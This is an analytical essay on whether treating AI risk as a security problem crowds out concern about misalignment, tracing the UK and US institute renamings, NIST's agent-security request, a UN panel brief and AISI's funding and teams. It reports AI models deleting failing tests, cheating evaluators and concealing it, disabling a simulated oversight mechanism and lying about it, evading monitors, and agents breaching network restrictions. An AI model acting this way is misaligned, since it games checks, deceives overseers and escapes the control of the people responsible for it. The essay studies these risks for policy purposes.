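# Does treating AI risk as a security problem crowd out concern about misalignment?

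## Safety, security, misalignment and what crowding out would mean

AI safety and AI security are overlapping fields that study how artificial intelligence causes harm and how to prevent it. Safety research developed around harm that nobody intended, while security research starts with people who attack AI systems or misuse them. For years "safety" was the usual term for both, but governments and companies now often describe the whole subject in terms of attackers, vulnerabilities and incidents. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect what Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, called "serious AI risks with security implications".

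Some AI risks involve no attacker. A model can pick up tendencies in training that its makers did not want, and act on them without anyone encouraging it to. The worry about crowding out is that the habit of looking for attackers leaves less attention, money and explanation for these risks. But security methods may also help with them.

US advocacy groups gave both answers within days of the British announcement. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy complained that the institute would now cover only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement, published in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, that security and safety "go hand in hand". Neither group based its view on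 anything the institute had done under its new name.

### Misuse, misalignment, safety and security

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system as a tool, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters that seem to come from a bank. The harm happens because the chatbot does what its user wants.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, and it can occur without an outside attacker. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may reward a stand-in for their goal because the goal itself is hard to measure. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human judges that the answers were right, but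 did not make the answers right more often. Second, a model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. The program had lost no skill, but it had the wrong disposition, which is how a model tends to behave across situations, as distinct from what it can do.

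Safety, in the older engineering sense, is protection against unintended harm, while security is protection against people who intend harm. Brakes that fade in heavy rain are a safety problem, and so is a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose because of gaps in its training data. Security problems include a thief copying the signal from a car key, or a web page with hidden instructions that make an AI assistant forward its owner's files to a stranger.

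Actual usage is less consistent. The experts whom Axios interviewed for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) agreed that security means protecting models from external threats, but not on what safety means. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and use "security" only for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. By that definition the fraudster's letters are a safety failure, but Kyle listed fraud among the risks that justified the word "security". One therefore has to look at which harms a mandate covers, since counting how often it contains the word "safety" is of little use.

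### The adversary as the dividing line

People disagree about the terms, but most in both fields accept that security assumes an intelligent adversary and safety does not. In the foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier writes that a reliable program has to work on "Murphy's computer", where errors and mistakes are random. A security engineer has to program what Anderson and Roger Needham called Satan's computer, where an adversary tries to cause errors at the worst possible moment.

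*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with an example. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), to catch accidental damage. The checksum is a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the rule to the message he receives, m′, and accepts it if CRC(m′) = S. This works well against noise, which very rarely changes a message in a way that still matches. It doesn't stop Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can write a new message, compute the right checksum for it and send both. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

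Lin and colleagues also base their definitions on intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem in their sense consists of an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or take it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

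*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier attempt, from May 2024, when the British and American institutes both still had "safety" in their names. It says that safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. From this distinction it derives two threat models, which describe who or what might cause harm, with what means and by what route. In the non-adversarial model, harm comes from accidents and design flaws. In the adversarial model, someone causes harm on purpose and changes tactics in response to defences.

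Protecting against accidents and protecting against attackers are different mathematical problems. For accidents, developers choose a model's parameters to minimize its average loss, meaning the error or harm it produces, over the inputs they expect. For attackers, they minimize the largest loss that anyone could cause by choosing the input. A failure that chance triggers once in a million tries barely changes the average, but an attacker who controls the trigger can produce it every time. Qi and colleagues point out that a safety filter can therefore reduce accidental harm and still fail completely against a determined user.

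Both papers classify misalignment as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues list "misaligned objectives" with software bugs as failures that involve no malice. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that pursues the goal of a mess-free room by disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess. Their safety category also includes the possibility that a system learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down, which they could still call speculative in 2024.

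### Why misalignment fits neither side

Misalignment fails the usual test for a security problem, because a bad disposition can do damage without an attacker. Nobody attacked anything when the coding assistant deleted the tests. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders, all of them people. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues likewise defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit.

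Misalignment does not fit neatly among accidents either. Methods for preventing accidents assume that the source of trouble does not react to precautions. A capable model may react, and Bengio and colleagues report signs of this. Some models can tell a test from real use, and penalising behaviour that evades oversight can produce a model whose outputs escape the monitor's detection instead. Either effect means that the failure rate measured in testing is no longer a fair estimate of the failure rate in use. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction all but invited this, so the study is better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunction into misalignment and "pure malfunction",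 where a system stops working as intended though nothing is wrong with its goals.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. The fourth category, structural risk, covers harm from the interaction of many people and systems. They define misalignment as harm that the system causes "knowingly" against its developer's intent, though they stretch "knowingly" to include an "instinctive" bias that the model learned. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access controls from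 computer security. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies the same approach to AI systems that do a company's own research. If misaligned, these systems could use their privileged "insider" position to sabotage evaluations or influence the training of their successors.

The comparison with an insider is useful, but it leaves out the possibility of retraining. An employer restricts what a dishonest employee can reach because it cannot change the employee's character, whereas a developer can retrain a model. People who think only about access have little reason to try this. The comparison also fits some cases less well, such as the program that ran to the old spot, which wasn't evading anyone.

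If restrictions leave a model's misalignment unfixed, how much that matters depends on how well the restrictions work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that an unaligned system might still stay under control if the safeguards are good enough, but researchers dispute whether they can be good enough for very capable systems. Reducing one risk also doesn't automatically reduce the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment is possible in principle without raising it. For example, a model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to a fraudster. An organisation whose only job was to prevent misuse would have no built-in reason to fund alignment, and would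 sometimes have a reason not to fund it.

### Three forms of crowding out

Crowding out means that one concern receives less attention, money or explanation than it would have had because another took its place. In AI, the first complaint was that safety was crowding out security. Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 that conflating the two fields could leave either on the "back burner", and their example was neglect of security. In Meta's 2023 technical report on Llama 2, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. Word counts are weak evidence, but their comparison with medical devices better shows how a concern can go unexamined for years when everyone assumes it is already covered. American manufacturers already worked under a risk framework for safety, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity.

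Turned round, so that security displaces misalignment, the complaint contains three separate claims.

One version of the claim is that misalignment falls outside what an organisation counts as the risk. If so, its mandate, threat models and reporting rules will list only harms with a human perpetrator, and staff who want to study a model's dispositions will have to present the work as a by-product of something else. A security document that names the model itself as a possible source of harm counts against this claim, and at least one does. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for advice on securing AI agents, which are models connected to tools that carry out many steps towards a task on their own. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers hostile data,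 planted backdoors and "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives. It includes uncompromised models only when their behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that it could expose secrets, corrupt data or systems, or interrupt a service. That would cover an agent that deletes a company's files but not one that flatters its user into a bad decision.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) gives more evidence against the claim about definition but makes a different criticism. Singhal finds that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks do cover models that evade control or undermine safeguards, but treat this as a security problem. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, with society's values determining what is tolerable. The companies instead measure a model against boundaries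 they set themselves. Singhal may not support calls for more attention to dispositions, however, because Singhal thinks the frameworks already put the model alone "on trial" and overlook the people who shaped it.

An organisation can include misalignment in its mandate but assign no staff to it. The claim about resources is that misalignment gets fewer people and less money than it would if AI risk were not treated as a security problem. If that is right, posts and grants should move from alignment to cyberattacks or weapons, and the share of research on misalignment should fall after the change of framing. Growing alignment teams, or security budgets that pay for alignment work, would count against the claim. Some funders do separate safety from security. Qi and colleagues cite a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation that explicitly excluded research on securing systems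 against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such research separately. For published work, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) offers a method that searches for keywords such as "goal misalignment" and "reward hacking" and was checked against 225 hand-labelled examples. The projects that matter most to this question are the hardest to classify, since a project on monitoring an untrusted model fits equally well under alignment or security.

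The main difficulty in identifying crowding out is establishing how much misalignment would otherwise have received. Suppose an institute spent £10 million on misalignment in the year before it adopted the language of security and £12 million in the year after (the figures are invented). If it would have spent £18 million under the old language, the change left misalignment with £6 million less, even though spending rose. If ministers had tired of talk about safety and would have cut the sum to £9 million, the change brought in an extra £3 million. The institute's accounts would show what it spent, but not what it would have spent under the old language.

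Comparing a renamed institute with one that kept its old name would help a little, but few institutes have kept their names, and they differ in size, budget and government. Interest in AI has also grown everywhere, which raises most institutes' budgets whatever they are called. A government that has lost interest in alignment might also cut the work and change the name together, in which case it would have made the cut anyway. The most convincing evidence would be a record of someone moving staff or money from misalignment to security and giving the new priority as the reason. Without such a record, a fall in spending on misalignment only suggests crowding out, and a rise does not rule it out.

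The last claim is that people explain and repair incidents only as security failures. Reiman and Rollenhagen, writing on safety management in 2011, quote Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". They observe that even major accidents have not always overturned a mistaken theory of safety, because people explained the accidents afterwards to fit the theory they already had. Something similar could happen with AI agents. If an agent left its test environment and entered another company's server without being instructed to, two things must have happened: the agent tried to get in, and a vulnerability let it. Investigators who look for vulnerabilities would find this one and fix it. Their account would be true, and the fix would prevent a second entry by that route, but the agent would still tend to try when it met another vulnerability.

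If this claim is right, reports on such incidents will focus on weak passwords, misconfigured networks and missing patches, and will recommend changes to the agent's surroundings but not to the model. It would count against the claim if investigators asked why the model attempted the attack, changed its training and then checked whether the behaviour returned in a setting with different weaknesses. A bulletin from the first day proves little either way, because sensible responders contain an attack before studying its cause. The account that investigators give months later is a better test. The choice of incidents also matters, because misuse and weak defences may fully explain an attack that a person ordered. Only cases in which nobody asked for the harm can show that concern about misalignment is being crowded out, so the AI agent attacks of 2026 are worth searching for such cases.

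## What the renamed institutes were told to work on

If the language of security has narrowed what governments count as AI risk, their instructions to the renamed institutes should reflect that. Britain explained its institute's new remit twice, ten days apart, and only the later texts mention risks from the models themselves.

### Britain's two accounts of the new remit

The UK government announced the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025 in a press release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. All the release's examples of serious risks involve people using AI to do harm, by making chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or committing crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It does not mention that a model might act against its developers' wishes. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised to protect citizens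 from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The government also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security agencies.

Kyle also insisted in the release that the institute's work "won't change". That work already came close to misalignment. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the remit at the time covered the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures, as well as crime and security. Taken literally, Kyle's promise meant this research would continue, though nothing else in the release mentioned it.

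Kyle gave a fuller account on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the list of weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and mentioned the risks of "tomorrow" only in the last paragraph. There he cited a warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He wrote that nobody yet knew how large these risks were, but that Britain could not ignore them. He repeated the warning the same day in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

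So the new name did not remove misalignment from the institute's job, since a minister formally told Parliament that the job included risks with no malicious user. But misuse got a new team and named partners, while risks from the models themselves got a paragraph at the end of the letter, with no team, target or deadline. When Kyle wrote in the letter that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", he was explaining why the institute should test models from every country, open or closed, and not referring to models that nobody has misused.

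Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had already made the broader point on the day of the renaming. In the press release he talks only about security, which he calls the institute's focus "from the start". But Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter issue from the same day, also quotes him as saying "It's not just bad actors that might use AI to threaten our security". He said the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The idea in Kyle's letter was therefore not new, but the government had left it out of its main announcement.

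When it renamed the institute, the government openly removed work on bias and freedom of speech. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, had wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI.

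The institute's website changed in the same direction. Transformer reports edits that Politico had noticed. The institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models. It also deleted references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and replaced a mention of "public accountability" with language about keeping the public "safe and secure". A change of framing can evidently remove a concern from an institute's remit, but the concern here was social harm. None of the reported edits dealt with human control of AI.

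### What the critics said was lost

Most of the objections at the time were about these deletions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the remit. The Independent reported that he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

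Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, feared instead that AISI would not be strict enough about security. AISI was going to work with the defence ministry's laboratory, and Khlaaf warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear AI models for military use before they were ready. Attackers could exploit weaknesses in such models or extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of AISI studying these dangers, but wanted evaluators who were independent of industry.

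Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation was calmer. In the statement MacKenzie published, he said that "the work needs to go on" whatever the name, and he described that work only as making AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

None of these four organisations mentioned misalignment, but that is only weak evidence that research on it was safe from cuts. Ada Lovelace, Full Fact and AI Now objected on the subjects they knew best, where they would have noticed cuts first. Transformer mentions "some people", whom it does not name, who had described the renaming as a move away from catastrophic and existential risk, so others apparently did see a threat to work on those risks.

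The newsletter's author thought the opposite, that Britain was returning to catastrophic risk. In the author's account, people had pushed hard in 2023 to treat bias and ethics as part of "AI safety". Combining the subjects made progress on each harder, because Republicans who disliked one part of a policy would block all of it. By dropping bias and calling the rest "security", Britain could continue the work on extreme risks and make it less of a partisan target. The author also thought the main motive was to please Donald Trump, who had just returned to the White House.

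If this is right, the word "security" protected research on misaligned models, and the renaming should be compared with what would have happened to that research under an unpopular name. The timing fits this explanation, since US vice-president JD Vance had criticised AI safety efforts at a summit in Paris that week, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration. But the author offered no evidence that British ministers had considered cutting the research, so it may not have needed protection.

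### The American renaming

The United States also renamed its institute, but used neither "safety" nor "security" in the new name. In late 2024 the congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name has since changed again. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

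The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's tasks. Lutnick complained in it that "censorship and regulations" had for too long passed under the guise of national security, yet most of the tasks concern national security. CAISI would evaluate AI capabilities for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model and that a particular signal triggers. From outside it can look much like misalignment, but here the suspected cause is a foreign developer. The statement does not mention models that pick up bad behaviour without anyone putting it there.

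The word "demonstrable" may do more to exclude misalignment than the failure to mention it. Kyle had argued that Britain should study risks from the models even though nobody knew their full extent, whereas Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on risks that were already demonstrable. Much of the evidence on misalignment in 2025 came from laboratory experiments whose relevance to real use was disputed, so an official following Lutnick's rule could easily have left it for later.

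Lutnick also wanted CAISI to have little power over companies. At an awards event the same day, he described it as somewhere "people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards" (Washington AI Network, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

Carson welcomed the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes him calling it a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and asking lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. Carson had said in February that security and safety go hand in hand, but in June he paired security with innovation.

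Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) were less pleased. They wrote in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that a security focus is measurable but "potentially narrow", whereas "safety" had implied attention to long-term risks and catastrophic threats. They asked CAISI to preserve long-term safety research, which would presumably include work on misalignment, though they didn't mention misalignment by name.

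But their main criticism was that innovation and speed had displaced safety. In their analysis of 10,068 public comments on the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan, 41% of submissions from big technology companies favoured faster development with fewer rules, while about 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The American renaming is therefore a poor test of whether a focus on security crowds out concern about misalignment. The administration was also promoting American industry and opposing regulation, and either aim could have pushed misalignment aside on its own.

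### Misaligned agents in American policy

Misalignment returned to American policy within weeks, mostly as a problem for defence and security. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended a research programme on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness to attack, led by the defence research agency DARPA together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Researchers need the same knowledge to find out whether a model has a bad disposition. The plan therefore gave a national security reason to study the inside of models, which Lutnick's statement a month earlier had not done.

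CAISI's January 2026 request for advice on securing AI agents is even more explicit, because it names misaligned objectives. In its online announcement, NIST described this risk as actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST told respondents it did not want comments on people misusing agents for cyberattacks, which it covers in separate guidelines. Contrary to what the claim about definition predicts, the request therefore counted an agent that deletes files against its user's wishes as a security risk but left out criminals who use an agent to break into a bank.

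Misalignment is much less prominent in the questions NIST asked. The phrases "misaligned objectives" and "specification gaming" (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) each occur once, in the background section. The questions cover threats, controls, testing methods and the environments in which agents operate. NIST cites better resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, as an example of a control on the model itself. NIST picked out nine questions for respondents short of time, and three of them concern ways to restrict, alter or monitor an agent's surroundings. Because NIST asked about model-level controls in general, someone could have replied with advice on training misaligned objectives out of models, but NIST did not ask for that specifically.

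*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. The respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information. These are sensible answers to the questions NIST asked. Misalignment was on the list of risks from the start, so if the security framing narrowed anything here, it narrowed the range of remedies.

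In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber defence. It asks developers to voluntarily let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Some technology companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. The order followed alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The alarm was almost entirely about what an attacker could do with the model, rather than how the model tended to behave. Officials could also use the 30 days to study how a model tends to behave, but an order on cyber defence gives them less reason to.

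### Human control in the newest texts

A United Nations body addressed misalignment much more directly that autumn. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which UN News (2026) calls the "first global, fully independent scientific body" for assessing AI's real impacts, published a preliminary report in July and a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September. The brief describes agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Without a person directing the individual steps, the agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

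The panel presented the incident as a warning about one route to loss of control, though it could have described it as a breach. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. On this route, it happens because capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel explains how training can produce such goals, for instance through reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly, or reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring itself. Greater capability can then help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it does. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it pointed out that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

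The panel also named cybersecurity in the brief, alongside aviation and nuclear power, as a field whose methods governments might borrow. It used security as a source of remedies and misalignment as the explanation, which suggests that a document can address both without one displacing the other. However, the panel is a scientific body that does not run an agency, and it made no recommendations.

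Britain's position moved in the same direction. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told the Commons liaison committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* the prime minister's fear that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people might be unable to control.

Burnham was relying on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". *UK Warns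 AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its statement that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. That statement describes misalignment and doesn't involve an attacker. The institute had had "security" in its name for 21 months by then, but we can't tell from the letter whether its directors would have raised the matter sooner under the old name.

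The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) turns the warning into a proposal. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
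- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI should serve good ends such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

The February 2025 announcement was devoted to misuse, and risks from the models themselves came up only in the last paragraph of a letter. The compact puts control of the models first and misuse last. Trump is an obvious obstacle to it. ABC News reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

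Burnham's most concrete domestic measures were about cyberattacks. One had just forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline, and he believed that AI tools had enabled it. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises the fines for breaking the rules. To help keep AI under human control, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that AISI would publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December. He also asked AI companies to be transparent, but these plans would not legally require a developer to report that its model had acted against instructions, even though a water company would have to report a serious attack on its systems.

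The Prime Minister's Office also cited £500 million of new money in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not break the sum down by purpose.

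## Where money, staff and research went after the UK renaming

AISI's own pages announce its grants, describe its teams and cover much of its research, so they can be used to check partly whether misalignment lost resources after the renaming. They don't include AISI's annual spending on misalignment, which would be the most useful figure.

### Budget and staff

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In research plans published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four. A footnote gives the purpose as "to maintain current operations". DSIT was therefore planning to cut AISI's funding by 9% and then freeze it, while the department's overall research budget grew faster than inflation. The figures start in April 2025, two months after the renaming, so we can't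 tell from them whether the new name brought AISI more money or less.

A year later the government changed course and announced another £120 million for AISI on 23 October 2026, along with £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money for AISI equals two years of its planned budget. Ministers said the package was needed to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise promised to "keep UK safe from threats". This fits the view that the language of security makes AI research easier to fund. But Hürriyet Daily News also reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing, which put pressure on governments however they described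 the risk.

Staff numbers have grown too. The taskforce that preceded the institute had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. AISI had more than 30 by May 2024 and, according to its *About* page, now has over 100 technical staff. That total covers all teams, so the share of new posts devoted to misalignment is unknown.

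### Which teams work on what

AISI was recruiting researchers to work on misalignment within a month of the renaming. In March 2025 it advertised research jobs in its Control and Alignment teams, to counter loss of control, and in its Safeguards Analysis team, to counter misuse.

Two months later, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* set out eleven areas of work. Four deal mainly with misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, and the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with them. Autonomous Systems, Control and Alignment deal mainly with misalignment. Societal Resilience and Human Influence study effects on society, and the remaining two develop methods of measurement. Societal Resilience, which was new in 2025, covers problems such as overreliance on AI and disruption to jobs, so the institute still studied social harm even though it had dropped bias.

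The Alignment team's work comes closest to addressing the worry about dispositions. The team expects that methods of overseeing or restricting very capable systems will probably be unreliable, and asks whether developers can stop such systems from attempting harm at all. It started with honesty because an honest system could help with the rest of alignment research without anyone having to fear sabotage. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a claim about a model, such as that it answers honestly, will hold if training has converged (settled on a stable result). Researchers then need separate evidence that real training converges.

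One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. AISI hoped to solve this problem, though perhaps only under strict assumptions. Little of this work resembles computer security, and an institute concerned only with attackers would have no obvious reason to fund it.

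The Control team does borrow from security. It studies how to restrain models that may be misaligned, mostly inside AI companies. It sketched what a company would have to show before trusting an AI agent to work on its systems without leaking data. The company would have to show that testers had drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the restrictions work as well in use as they did in testing, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The team also planned to study which lessons from "traditional security (targeted at human threats)" apply to AI agents.

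In May 2025, AISI was better equipped to measure whether a model could escape than whether it would try. Its Autonomous Systems team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, but was still planning its tests of whether models are inclined to preserve themselves or subvert controls.

AISI has since reorganised some of this work. In a job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, it describes a Red Team, which plays the attacker to find weaknesses. One of the team's three sub-teams works on "detecting, evaluating and understanding misalignment". As late as November 2025, AISI described the Red Team as a group that tested safeguards against misuse.

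### The Alignment Project

AISI's clearest financial commitment to research on misalignment is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

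AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable, hoping this will let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. All three projects aim to change how models are built or how they behave.

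AISI's other grant schemes offered much less per project than the £1 million that a single alignment project could receive. The first, which opened in October 2024 while the institute still had "safety" in its name, funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI. Grants went up to £200,000, so the scheme can't have cost more than £4 million. AISI's *Grants* describes a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened three weeks after the renaming for research "in fields such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse" and has the same limit per grant.

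The £15 million in launch funding, about $20 million at the time, was also large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) grants for alignment went from nothing to £27 million in the year after it adopted the language of security. That growth is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that security displaced work on misalignment. However, the £27 million includes private money, and some of the private funders might have paid for alignment research anyway. The only contribution for which AISI gives a figure is OpenAI's £5.6 million.

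The fund has also stalled. In February 2026 AISI promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, it had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. If AISI moved the money to cyber work, this would be the best example of crowding out in its record. But the backers may equally have funded only one round, or staff may have been busy supervising 60 projects. The lapse matters because the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* cites this fund as its example of public investment in research on "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control".

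### What the institute's tests measured

AISI tests models from the leading companies, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of results on more than 30 systems. Loss of control is one of six areas the report covers, alongside cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society.

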